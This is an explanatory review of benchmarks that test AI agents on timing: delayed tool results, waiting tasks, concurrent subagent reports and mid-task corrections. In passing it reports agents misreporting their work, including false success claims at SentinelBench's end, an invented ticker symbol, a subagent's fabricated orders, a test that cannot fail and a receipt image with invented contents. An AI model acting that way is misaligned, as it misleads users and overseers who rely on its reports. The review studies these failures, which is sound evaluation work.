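Newer models do better on the Time scenarios than GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which date from 2025. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) used *SCLATE*, an Apple platform for testing agents over long periods, to run Gaia2's 800 original scenarios on 15 combinations of model and scaffold. The scaffolds were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and an agent platform called Hermes. As in Gaia2's default mode, simulated time passed while the models generated their output.

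The best combination on the Time scenarios scored 34.4%, compared with 8.5% for the best model in the original study, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking. GPT-5 (high) coincidentally also scored 34.4% in instant mode, where the clock did not run while the agent was thinking. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code had the best overall score, 62.8%, compared with an average of about 48% for GPT-5 (high) over the same five groups of scenarios in the original study.

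The two studies used different scaffolds, and Jung and colleagues note that their scores also depend on the speed of each scaffold and provider. The fourfold rise on the Time scenarios could therefore come from better models, faster servers, better scaffolds or a mixture of these.

The new platform is a less likely cause. Jung and colleagues ran the same agent on Meta's platform and on their own, using 50 scenarios with seven repetitions each. Events occurred in the same order and within about two seconds of their scheduled times, and the success rates on the two platforms overlapped.

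The newer agents still struggled most with events that occur during a run. Search and Execution were the easiest groups for all 15 combinations, and no combination scored above 37.5% on Adaptability. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking had reached 42.1% on Adaptability in 2025, so the improvement on Time did not extend to every kind of scenario with mid-run events.

### Reading new input while reasoning

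Using a faster model shortens the period in which it can miss an event. Another approach is to let the model read new input while it is reasoning. Some specialized systems already do something similar. According to Yakushev and colleagues, voice assistants may listen and speak while a slower process thinks in the background, and robot controllers often pair a fast process that acts with a slow one that plans.

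The AsyncLLM framework lets developers build such agents from general-purpose models without retraining them. The developer divides the agent into coroutines, which are pieces of a program that can pause and resume while others run. Each coroutine runs the same model and writes to its own block of memory. This memory holds the internal values that the model computes for text it has read and then uses to generate more text. A "view" determines which blocks a coroutine can read, and in what order.

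In one example, a "thinker" reads the user's request and its own reasoning so far. A "writer" reads the same text and its own summary, and updates the user whenever the thinker finishes a paragraph. The writer reads the thinker's memory directly, so the thinker doesn't have to send it the reasoning. A monitoring agent could use a third kind of coroutine, a "probe" that watches incoming data and alerts the thinker to important changes. With a probe on the calendar, the Lisbon agent could have learned about the new meeting time at 9:00:20, while it was still comparing flights.

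Sharing memory is difficult because many models store each token's position by rotating a vector (a list of numbers) through an angle that depends on the position. The same block can have a different position in each coroutine's view, and rotating all its stored vectors again for every new token would be slow. AsyncLLM avoids this with an identity from earlier work:

⟨ρ(q, i), ρ(k, j)⟩ = ⟨ρ(q, i − j), k⟩

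Here *q* is the vector for the token the model is processing, at position *i*, and *k* is a stored vector for an earlier token, at position *j*. The function ρ rotates a vector to a position, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which the model uses to compute how strongly it attends to the earlier token. The two positions affect the result only through the distance between them, so AsyncLLM can rotate the new vector to suit each block and leave the stored ones unchanged. Many recent models also have layers that compress everything read so far into a single state. For these layers, AsyncLLM stores the change that each block makes to the state, and can then apply the changes in the order each view requires.

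If coroutines write their blocks one after another, the result is mathematically the same as reading the text in sequence. But when they write at the same time while reading each other's blocks, the result doesn't match any sequential order, so an evaluator can't exactly reproduce the run by giving the model the finished text in any fixed order. Yakushev and colleagues report that the models can still make sense of the shared memory.

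Yakushev and colleagues used Qwen 3.x models to build agents that follow live video, play video games and monitor computer systems. The models could also define and change their own coroutines, but not yet reliably. The method requires access to a model's internal memory, so developers can't use it with models they can reach only through a provider's text interface.

### Waiting for something to happen

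Some tasks consist mostly of waiting. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft Research, tests whether agents can watch a website for minutes at a time. It has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a job board and a stock-trading site. In a typical task, the agent must watch the job board and apply for any new role that requires Kubernetes skills. Gaia2 can notify agents of many events, but agents in SentinelBench have only a web page that changes over time.

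In 38 tasks, the agent only has to watch and report. In another 42, it has to do more, such as open messages to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. These 20 tasks catch agents that simply claim success near the end.

The main experiment compared two waiting tools. The first, sleep, pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The second, wait_for, takes a description of the awaited event and compares the page's text with an earlier copy once per second. It calls the model only when new text appears, to check whether the event has happened.

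Each task lasts up to ten minutes by default, and the researchers also stretched the tasks to 40 minutes. The results for GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort, were:

| Task length and tool | Tasks solved | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, wait_for | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 seconds |
| 10 minutes, sleep | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 seconds |
| 40 minutes, wait_for | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 seconds |
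| 40 minutes, sleep | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 seconds |

The clearest result is that the sleep tool cost more than wait_for, almost ten times as much in the 40-minute tasks. This was because agents often slept for only five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and each check required another call to the model.

The difference in success is less certain, since a gap of seven tasks in 100 could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 solved more of the tasks that only needed watching, and more of those in which nothing happened, with wait_for than with sleep. But it solved fewer of the 42 tasks that required further action, 21 compared with 25. This may be because wait_for watches only the open page, while these tasks often require the agent to look elsewhere.

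Many of the failures with sleep happened because the agent gave up too soon, not because it thought too slowly. It sometimes checked the page, correctly recognized that the event hadn't happened, and ended the task anyway. Most of its failures in the 40-minute tasks were of this kind, and making the model faster would not prevent them.

SentinelBench is more lenient about lateness than Gaia2. Most of its conditions stay true once they are met, so an agent can react a minute late and still pass. Maldaner and colleagues measure reaction time from when the condition is met until the agent reports finishing, including time spent clicking through pages and filling in a form. Gaia2's agents avoid those steps by calling the apps' tools directly. Even so, more than half of GPT-5.4's successful runs would have failed under a 27-second limit, with either tool and at both task lengths.

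## Can agents use the time while tool results are pending?

An agent with several errands can work on one while it waits for a result it needs for another. Suppose a user gives an agent two tasks. Task A is to buy shares in a company called Alpha Tech, which takes three calls: find the ticker symbol, look up the price and place the order. Task B is to create a directory inside an existing folder, which takes two calls: open the folder and create the directory. Each call in task A takes 4 seconds and each call in task B takes 3 seconds. Ignoring the time the model needs to write the calls, the agent takes 18 seconds if it makes them one at a time. If it overlaps the two tasks, it takes 12:

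| Seconds | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ticker search starts | Opening the folder starts |
| 3 | | Folder opens, creating the directory starts |
| 4 | Symbol arrives, price lookup starts | |
| 6 | | Directory exists, task B is finished |
| 8 | Price arrives, order starts | |
| 12 | Order confirmed, task A is finished | |

The two tasks can't finish in under 12 seconds, however the calls are scheduled, because each call in task A depends on the one before it. For example, the agent can't look up a price without the symbol. Task A is the critical path, which is the chain of dependent calls that takes the longest. Taking one second off each of its calls would save three seconds, but making both of task B's calls instant would save no time.

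A scaffold that returns results in batches would also finish in 12 seconds here, because the calls happen to pair up well. If task B's calls took 6 seconds and 1 second instead, the batches would take 14 seconds, since the price lookup would have to wait for the folder to open. An agent that acts on each result as it arrives would still take 12 seconds. Such an agent has to identify which calls depend on others, keep track of pending calls and return to each task when its result arrives.

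### AsyncTool's delays

Shi and colleagues tested 19 models on these skills with AsyncTool. They took tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and from NESTFUL, a benchmark in which the output of one call feeds into the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the tasks so that each needed a fixed order of calls, and people corrected the results until all 358 tasks ran without errors. The researchers then combined these tasks into 252 pairs and 460 groups of three, making 712 test instances.

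The share purchase and the new directory come from one of their examples. The agent sees both tasks at the start and makes one call per reply, labelling each call with its task. It first asks for Alpha Tech's symbol, then switches to the other task and opens the folder. The response to the second call also contains the symbol, ALPH, and the agent continues alternating until both tasks are done.

AsyncTool counts delay in turns, not seconds. A pending result arrives after the same number of turns whether the model reasons for a second or a minute before its next call, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent finished in 12 seconds or 18. It also can't show whether an agent started the slowest tool first. With two tasks and a delay of one turn, an agent that alternates between them finds each result ready when it needs it, without estimating how long any tool will take.

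Alternating between tasks stops working when one task is finished or the delay is longer. With a delay of two turns, an agent that has made one call for each of two tasks has nothing useful to do on its third turn. The instructions require one function call per reply and don't mention any way to wait, so some premature calls may be partly due to the rules of the test.

Shi and colleagues score each run at three levels. At the step level, they compare the function names and arguments with the correct ones. At the subtask level, they check whether the agent made the right calls for each task and left the task's data in the right state. At the task level, an instance counts as solved only if every task in it passes both checks. Extra calls alone don't fail the check on calls, so an agent that looks up a wrong symbol and then the right one can still pass.

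### What the scores measure

GPT-4.1 had the best overall score, 38.06%:

| Model | Function names (F1) | Single tasks solved | Whole instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 60.7% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 86.1 | 56.2% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 12.5% | 1.3% |

F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls if the agent leaves out needed calls or adds wrong ones. Even Llama 3.1 8B usually chose the right functions but rarely got a whole task right.

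All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do. GPT-5's low rank has a different cause from its failure on Gaia2's timed scenarios. Slow reasoning hurt it there, but AsyncTool doesn't count reasoning time.

The low overall scores partly result from the all-or-nothing rule. If GPT-4.1 solved each task independently with a probability of 67.1%, it would completely solve about 36% of instances, slightly below its actual 38%. The drop from 67% to 38% is therefore not evidence that handling several tasks at once makes each one harder, although it still could.

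The same reasoning applies to adding a third task. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 42% of the pairs and 27% of the groups of three, which is about the drop we would expect if the tasks were independent. (Shi and colleagues report the fall as 42.56% to 32.44%, but 32.44% is the model's score over all 712 instances.) Qwen3-8B solved 21% of the pairs, which would imply 9% of the groups of three, but it solved only 5%. For this small model, the third task seems to have interfered with the other two.

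A better way to measure the effect of delay is to run the same instances with immediate results. Shi and colleagues report the scores for four open models, which work out over all 712 instances as follows:

| Model | Immediate results | Delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 31% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 5% |

The strongest of the four lost about a fifth of its score, and the others lost more than half. Since the tasks are the same, the delay is the likely cause. But Qwen2.5-72B failed 60% of the instances even with immediate results, so most of its failures can be explained without the delay. Shi and colleagues also compare several models' AsyncTool scores with their accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard, but only in a chart, without the numbers needed to calculate how well one predicts the other.

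Changing the length of the delay changed the ranking. When every result took two turns, GPT-4.1 fell from 38.1% to 26.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 28.9% to 14.6%. Qwen-Max rose from 25.6% to 30.8% and ranked first among the models tested. It is unclear why a longer delay would help it. A developer who chose a model from the main results would have picked GPT-4.1, even for tools with a two-turn delay, where Qwen-Max did better.

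### Acting too early, forgetting and mixing up tasks

The clearest failure in AsyncTool is acting before a needed result is back. In one run, an agent requested Alpha Tech's ticker symbol and got a message that the function was still running. It immediately looked up the price of "ATGL", a symbol it had made up. Shi and colleagues report that weaker models often did this, while stronger ones recognized the dependency and worked on the other task.

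Agents also forgot tasks. In another run, an agent with three tasks finished two, declared everything complete and never started the third, which was to find and comment on a social media post. Smaller models forgot tasks more often, and forgetting was more common with three tasks than with two.

A third failure is confusing the tools for different tasks. After asking for the ticker symbol, one agent opened the folder, which was a sensible next step, but it labelled the call as part of the share purchase, so the call did nothing for the directory task. Models rarely recovered after mixing up two tasks.

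An agent that switches often between tasks isn't necessarily using its waiting time well. Shi and colleagues measured the longest run of consecutive turns that each agent spent on one task. Some small models switched often, so their runs were short, but they solved few instances. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus stayed on the same task longer and did much better. Switching helps only if the other task has a call ready to make. Each switch also gives the agent more to keep track of, such as which results are pending and what it planned to do with them.

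Some of these failures come from unfamiliarity with the format. Adding one example of a successful run to the instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.3% to 6.7% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 31.0% to 34.6%. Both scores remained low, so unfamiliarity with the format was not the main cause.

### Choosing between one call and several

An agent also has to recognize dependencies when it can make several calls in one turn, even if all the results come back before the next turn. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 compound requests, such as one to check the dates of upcoming holidays, recommend a destination, write an itinerary and book a hotel. The agents could choose from 141 tools, including web search, maps and calendars. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each request into subtasks and judged what share of them the agent had completed. Its scores had a correlation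 of 0.84 with human scores.

The models scheduled their calls very differently on the harder half of the benchmark:

| Model | Subtasks completed | Tool-calling turns | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.7% | 35.0 | 218 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0% | 6.0 | 343 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 2.5 | 77 seconds |
| QwQ-32B | 29.4% | 1.05 | 171 seconds |

GLM-4.5 mostly made one call at a time, while GPT-4o tended to make several together. QwQ-32B often requested everything in a single turn, including calls that depended on each other's results. The agent that made up a ticker symbol made the same mistake, but here waiting one turn would have avoided it.

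The table also shows that the number of turns is a poor substitute for time. DeepSeek-R1 used about a sixth as many turns as GLM-4.5 but took over two minutes longer. A benchmark that counts only turns would wrongly rate DeepSeek-R1 as much faster.

The table compares different models, so it can't show how much scheduling affected their scores. Xu and colleagues also compared the default setting, which allowed parallel calls, with one that required the same model to make its calls one after another. GLM-4.5 completed 71.8% of subtasks with sequential calls and 63.1% with parallel ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning between calls helps models avoid mistakes about dependencies. But sequential calls took longer, with DeepSeek-R1's average time rising from 362 to 424 seconds.

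Training may reduce this trade-off. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 requests, rewarding it for completing subtasks and for making calls in parallel. On the harder half of the benchmark, its completion rate rose from 26.8% to 33.1% and its time fell from 42 to 36 seconds. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the rewards in training and also judged the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce output that Gemini rates highly. The trained model also became much better at choosing tools, which could account for some of the gain.

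### Delay or harder tasks?

The largest reported gap between sequential and asynchronous tasks comes from a simulated kitchen. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) has agents prepare sandwiches, burgers and soups by choosing one action at a time. In the synchronous tasks, all meat starts out cooked. In the asynchronous tasks, the agent has to cook, fry or boil some ingredients, which takes several steps, and it can do other things in the meantime, such as cutting lettuce while a patty cooks. An agent passes if it finishes the dish within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. GPT-4o solved 47% of the synchronous tasks and 11% of the asynchronous ones.

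The asynchronous tasks are also harder for reasons unrelated to waiting. Their shortest solutions average 43 steps, compared with 30 for the synchronous set, and they use stoves, fryers and sinks as well as cutting boards. GPT-4o's most common mistake in them was to break the rule that a station can hold only one item while the agent uses it. An agent can make this mistake even if nothing takes time, and it accounted for 53% of GPT-4o's asynchronous failures and 25% of its synchronous ones.

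Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues partly separated the two causes by rerunning the first three asynchronous tasks with instant cooking. These tasks use the same ingredients as the first three synchronous ones, plus one that the agent has to cook or fry. With ten versions of each task, the results were:

| Version of the first three tasks | Solved by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Synchronous set | 23 of 30 |
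| Asynchronous set with instant cooking | 16 of 30 |
| Asynchronous set with normal cooking | 9 of 30 |

The extra ingredient and the delay each reduced the number of successes by seven, so about half of the gap on these tasks seems to come from timing. Thirty attempts per version are too few to divide the gap precisely, and a difference of seven could be partly luck. The researchers didn't rerun the other seven asynchronous tasks, where GPT-4o solved only 2 of 70 versions. Several of those tasks have solutions of more than 40 steps, so their difficulty may matter more than the delay.

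Robotouille counts cooking delays in steps, so the agent's thinking takes no time, as in AsyncTool. The 11% is also out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. The share of the gap that comes from delay may also differ for newer models. If a model makes fewer mistakes with stations, timing could account for a larger or smaller share of its remaining trouble.

The researchers also tested unexpected changes, which had a larger effect than delay. In six of the synchronous tasks, they added a one-in-three chance that a cut ingredient would become uncut, at most once per run. GPT-4o's successes fell from 28 of 60 to 5 of 60. When it did succeed, the change had usually happened right after the cutting, while the agent was still at the board. An agent waiting for a patty knows that a change is coming, but here the agent's plan included no step for checking the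 lettuce again.

### Placeholders for pending results

Agents in AsyncTool have to keep track of pending results themselves, but a scaffold can do much of this for them. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, built a scaffold layer called AsyncFC that uses futures, which are programming placeholders for values that don't exist yet.

When the model calls a search tool to find Alpha Tech's ticker symbol, AsyncFC starts the search in the background and immediately returns a placeholder. The call appears to have returned, so the model can continue and even request the price lookup, using the placeholder as the symbol. AsyncFC holds this second call until the search finishes, replaces the placeholder with "ALPH" and then runs the lookup. The agent that made up "ATGL" could not request the next step early in this way.

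The model still needs some of the actual values. If the user wants the shares only if they cost less than $1,320, the model needs the price before it can decide whether to buy. AsyncFC adds finished results to the conversation between turns, and the model can call `await_future` if it can't continue without a pending result.

Calls can also affect each other without passing values, for example if one writes a file that another reads. By default, AsyncFC runs tools one at a time in the order the model requested them, so a tool can run while the model generates text but not while another tool runs. If developers state which data each tool reads and changes, AsyncFC runs tools at the same time when they don't conflict. If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels the calls that depend on it, lets the others continue and reports the failed and cancelled calls to the model.

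Feng and colleagues give a formula for the largest possible speed-up:

R = (T_LLM + T_tool) / max(T_LLM, T_cp)

T_LLM is the total time the model spends generating text, T_tool is the time all the tool calls would take if run one after another, and T_cp is the length of the critical path. The numerator is the time a sequential agent needs. The denominator is the larger of the two times that remain when the model and the tools overlap perfectly.

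In the example with the shares and the directory, T_tool is 18 seconds and T_cp is 12. If the model needs 12 seconds of generation in total, a sequential agent takes 30 seconds and an agent with perfect overlap takes 12, a speed-up of 2.5. If the model needs 60 seconds, the times are 78 and 60 seconds, and the speed-up is only 1.3. Slower reasoning thus reduces the speed-up from overlapping. Real agents can't reach these maximum speed-ups, because the first tool can't start until the model has requested it, and the model sometimes has to read a result before it can continue.

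The measured gains were smaller than 2.5 but fairly consistent:

| Test | Model | Compared with | Speed-up | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tools run one at a time | 1.40 | 79.0%, 79.3% |
| Berkeley web search, two tasks at once | GPT-4o | One call per turn | 1.26 | 54.8%, 53.2% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), two tasks at once | GPT-4o | One call per turn | 1.24 | 75.0%, 75.0% |
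| Berkeley multi-turn tasks, 10-second delay added | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Parallel calls | 1.17 | 62.0%, 65.3% |

A speed-up of 1.40 means the agent needs about 29% less time. The software repair result is the most useful because it comes from 300 tasks with a recent model and real tool delays. Parallel calling alone gave a speed-up of only 1.04 on the same tasks. No difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the web search comparison covers only 31 pairs of tasks, too few to rule out a moderate loss.

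The results suggest that delay doesn't have to make agents less accurate. Models lost a fifth to more than half of their score in AsyncTool, where they had to manage pending calls themselves, but hardly any accuracy with AsyncFC. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Running AsyncTool's instances with placeholders would show how much of the loss comes from the way the scaffold presents a pending result.

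With AsyncFC, the agent's safety depends on the tool descriptions. Feng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write these descriptions and compared them with human ones for 1,812 pairs of functions. The model missed about a fifth of the real conflicts, and each miss could let two calls run at the same time when they should run in sequence. The agent's accuracy on the benchmark still stayed at 68.0%, perhaps because the affected pairs seldom came up together. Even perfect descriptions cover only the agent's own calls, so the scheduler has no record of edits that someone else makes to a file the agent is using.

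Some newer models support pending calls directly. According to OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, developers can mark a tool as asynchronous for GPT-6 Astra and later models. The model then continues after calling the tool, and the developer's program sends the result later with the original call's identifier. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model wait for particular results. OpenAI advises sending those results before the message that ends the wait, so that the model has them when it resumes. The model can also ask the user a question this way, such as who a report is for, and gather facts until the answer comes.

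OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to use the actual result when it arrives and "never invent it". Shi and colleagues observed models inventing results, and OpenAI's guide doesn't report how often GPT-6 Astra still does this. The only support the older models in AsyncTool had was a line in their instructions saying they could switch tasks while a call was unfinished, so their scores are weak evidence about a model with built-in support.

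## How do agents handle results and instructions that arrive in mid-task?

Some results stay the same however late they arrive. An agent that needs the ticker symbol for Alpha Tech, for example, only has to wait for it, whether that takes one turn or two. A subagent's report may be out of date when it arrives, so the main agent has to decide whether to rely on it, which finished work it affects and which checks to repeat. The agent faces much the same decisions when a user sends a correction halfway through a task.

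### How Async-RBench delivers reports

The earlier example of an outdated test report comes from Async-RBench, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues. Its 200 tasks are adapted from five existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, Gaia2 and SWE-bench. In each task, the main agent starts with at least two subagents, which run at the same time in separate workspaces while the main agent keeps working. To use a file that a subagent has produced, the main agent has to bring it into its own workspace.

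The harness includes a controller that holds each subagent's report until the task reaches a state the designers specified. For example, it can hold subagent B's report until the main agent has received subagent A's, or until a certain file exists. Without the controller, subagents would report as soon as they finished, so the order of reports would vary from run to run, and a report meant to overturn a decision might arrive before the main agent had made it. The controller adds at most one new report to each model call. By default, it then gives the main agent up to four replies to deal with that report before releasing another. If the specified state hasn't occurred within a maximum time, the controller releases the report anyway and logs the exception.

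The controller gives the main agent no hint about whether a report is current or what to do with it. The tasks cover eight scenarios, with 25 tasks each:

| Scenario | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late authoritative result | An invoice's details arrive after the agent has checked the summary table | Enter the details and check the record |
| Stale result | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newly agreed price of $42 | Keep the new price |
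| Conflicting results | New evidence about a slow database arrives after the agent has ranked the likely causes | Rank them again by the evidence, whatever order it came in |
| Duplicate | A subagent's completion message arrives a second time | Avoid doing anything twice |
| Partial, then complete | Extracts from two spreadsheets arrive before the finished merge | Treat the extracts as provisional |
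| Subagent failure | A delivery subagent declines its part of an order | Reassign that part and keep the other routes |
| Wider scope | An audio track arrives after the agent has planned to put it on one slide | Make it play across all the slides |
| Straggler | A key diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run at once | Decide whether to wait or cancel, and keep finished work |

In one recorded run, the main agent had to choose settings for a program that runs on several processors. One subagent reported version 2 of the official settings, and a later report still cited version 1. The main agent correctly used version 2, but an agent that always trusted the latest report would have used version 1. In another run, scans of a code repository disagreed about whether it contained a leaked secret. Scans of the current files and their history found nothing, but another scan found the secret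 in leftover data that no branch referred to. Each scan was right about the part of the repository it had searched, but an agent that went with the majority would have missed the secret.

### Scoring the response to a report

The designers wrote a contract for each task, which the agent never sees. The contract specifies what the agent must change because of the report, what valid work it must preserve, what it must not do, what it must check again, and what outcome must hold when the run ends. It doesn't prescribe the steps. In the software repair, the agent has to adapt its patch to the cleaned-up code, keep another subagent's server setup and rerun the affected tests.

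Each part of the contract gets a score between 0 and 1. The Dynamic Replanning Score (DRS) combines them:

DRS = (100 / n) × Σ (Pᵢ + Qᵢ) / 2

The sum runs over the *n* reports being scored, and every task in Async-RBench has just one. Pᵢ is the process score, which averages the scores for changing, preserving, avoiding and checking, leaving out any that don't apply. Qᵢ is the outcome score.

Zeng and colleagues examine a run in which GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a research proposal about generating images. A subagent's report added requirements on speed and memory use.

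| Part of the contract | Score | What Terra did |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 1 | Added the new requirements |
| Preserve | 1 | Kept the original research goals |
| Avoid | – | The contract listed nothing to avoid |
| Check again | 0 | Never reviewed the revised proposal |
| Outcome | 1 | The final proposal met the wider requirements |

The process score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3 and the outcome score is 1, so the DRS is 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2, or about 83.3. A test that scored only the finished proposal would have given this response full marks.

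Scores from different tasks aren't quite comparable. If the contract had listed something to avoid and Terra had avoided it, the process score would have been 3/4 and the DRS 87.5, for the same behaviour. The process score also penalises forbidden steps that the agent later undoes, which a check of the final state doesn't. An agent that places an order twice and then cancels the second order can still get full marks for the outcome, but it loses process credit for the duplicate order.

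Human auditors checked the automatic scoring of 405 runs and agreed with it on 96.6% of the scored items. Zeng and colleagues traced every disagreement to infrastructure failures, which they fixed before repeating the affected runs.

They also tested whether the score depends on how an agent uses the report. For three agents, they started from the state just before the report arrived and compared three continuations. A blind continuation replayed what the same model had done without seeing the report, and scored between 3.7 and 16.1. The agents' own responses scored between 19.2 and 39.7. A reference program written for each event scored between 96.4 and 98.8. The reference results show that agents can satisfy the contracts, though the program knew each contract in advance. The blind continuations scored above zero because an agent that does nothing new can still preserve valid work.

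### Low scores on duplicates and failures

Zeng and colleagues ran nine agents three times on every task, using the same model for the main agent and its subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall DRS, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, 19.2. The scenarios differed even more than the agents:

| Scenario | Average DRS | Highest DRS |
|---|---|---|
| Straggler | 60.7 | 85.9 |
| Wider scope | 57.5 | 69.4 |
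| Stale result | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Conflicting results | 31.2 | 41.5 |
| Late authoritative result | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Partial, then complete | 21.3 | 31.2 |
| Subagent failure | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| Duplicate | 8.6 | 18.5 |

The result for duplicates is odd, since the right response to a duplicate is mostly to leave things alone. A scoring rule may explain this. A run scores zero if the main agent ends it before the report arrives. A duplicate can only arrive after the original, so an agent that finishes promptly may never receive it. That agent may have done nothing wrong, but it gets the same zero as one that repeated every step. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule mixes early endings with bad responses, so the 8.6 does not measure how often agents mishandle duplicates they actually receive.

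The same rule could lower the scores for subagent failures, but ending early is harder to excuse there because part of the work is still missing. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 35.8 in this scenario, and no other agent scored above 17. In one run, a subagent assigned the delivery part of a food-ordering app made up eight sample orders unrelated to the app's real data. The main agent rejected this work, wrote the delivery part itself and kept the work of the other three subagents.

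Zeng and colleagues also labelled the faults in a sample of 106 runs. The most common fault was unreliable checking. For example, one agent wrote a test that printed "FAIL" when something was wrong but didn't raise an error, so the test could never fail. Another agent couldn't find a receipt it needed and created an image of one with invented contents, much like the agent in AsyncTool that made up a ticker symbol.

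Telling agents to reconsider more often helped only a little. Zeng and colleagues instructed three agents to keep finished work but rebuild the rest of their plan after every report. DRS rose by 2.6 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, 3.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.7 for Gemini 3 Flash, and the number of model calls rose by 7.5–10.2%. The researchers didn't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the gains may have been small because agents ignored the instruction or because the new plans contained the same mistakes. Replanning also doesn't help if the agent misjudges whether the report is current.

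### One report at a time or all together

Zeng and colleagues also ran the same tasks in a second mode, called batched delivery. The subagents still run at the same time, but the main agent receives all their reports together, after every subagent has finished, failed or timed out. The table compares the share of whole tasks solved in each mode and repeats each agent's DRS, which the researchers calculated only for reports delivered one at a time.

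| Model | Solved, batched | Solved, one at a time | DRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% | 38.2% | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3% | 38.8% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2% | 34.3% | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 34.7% | 30.6 |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 25.5% | 20.8% | 33.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2% | 19.2% | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 21.3% | 18.7% | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7% | 17.0% | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3% | 12.3% | 19.2 |
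| Average | 29.7% | 26.0% | 32.6 |

All nine agents did worse when reports came one at a time, and on average they lost about an eighth of their successes. The ranking hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 swapped places with GPT-5.6 Terra, and GPT-5.6 Luna swapped with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

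Here *d* is the number of places an agent moves between the two rankings. Four agents moved one place each, so Σd² is 4. With nine agents, ρ is 1 − 24/720, or about 0.97. A developer who chose a model by its batched scores would have chosen well for the other mode too.

Batched scores were a poorer guide to how agents respond to individual reports. The same formula gives a correlation of 0.75 between the batched and DRS rankings. Qwen3.7 Plus ranked seventh for tasks solved and third for DRS, so it apparently handled reports well and failed elsewhere. The 0.75 is a rough figure because there are only nine agents and some are less than a point apart on DRS.

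The drop from 29.7% to 26.0% is probably real. If the mode made no difference and the agents were independent, the chance of all nine scoring lower would be 1 in 512. But they aren't independent, because they all worked on the same 200 tasks with the same controller, and a few tasks that suit batched delivery could have lowered every score. The evidence for any single agent is weaker. DeepSeek V4 Pro's one-point drop, for example, is a difference of six runs in 600.

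The drop measures less than the full difference between sequential and concurrent work, because the subagents still overlap in batched delivery and can still contradict each other. A fully sequential version would run one subagent at a time, each starting from the finished work of the one before, so no report could be out of date when it arrived. The comparison may therefore understate the total effect of concurrency. However, the controller deliberately releases reports at awkward moments, so the effect in everyday use could be smaller. The researchers also ran the subagents afresh in each mode, so the main agent didn't receive identical reports across modes.

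Some of the difference may come from whether the agent or the harness is responsible for waiting. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer after receiving one subagent's report, while another subagent still had half of the plans. Ending the run cancelled that subagent, and the task failed. In the batched run, the harness waited for both sets of plans, so the agent could not finish too early.

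In another failure, agents acted before looking at the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 had to recover a database whose latest changes were in an encrypted log. In the batched runs, both decoded the log first. When reports came one at a time, both opened the database before any report arrived, without backing up the log, and then filled in records by guessing. The subagents' reports didn't contain the full answer in either mode, so missing information can't fully explain the failure. Zeng and colleagues warn that such pairs of runs don't prove that the delivery mode caused the failure.

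Delivering reports one at a time also made the main agent use more tokens in all nine cases. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the main agent used twice as many, while its subagents used about the same number as before.

### Users who change their minds

A user can interrupt an agent to change the task or correct how the agent is doing it. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' conversations with coding agents, a user asked for an edit to a README file. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

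Whether the model receives such a message in time depends on the scaffold. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the scaffold can queue the message for the next turn, pass it to the model at the next step, or refuse it if the current turn is about to end. An accepted message should reach the model exactly once. One suggested test is to send three messages during a turn, kill the program and check that each message still arrives once and in order. An evaluator who sees an agent ignore a correction should therefore first check that the scaffold delivered it.

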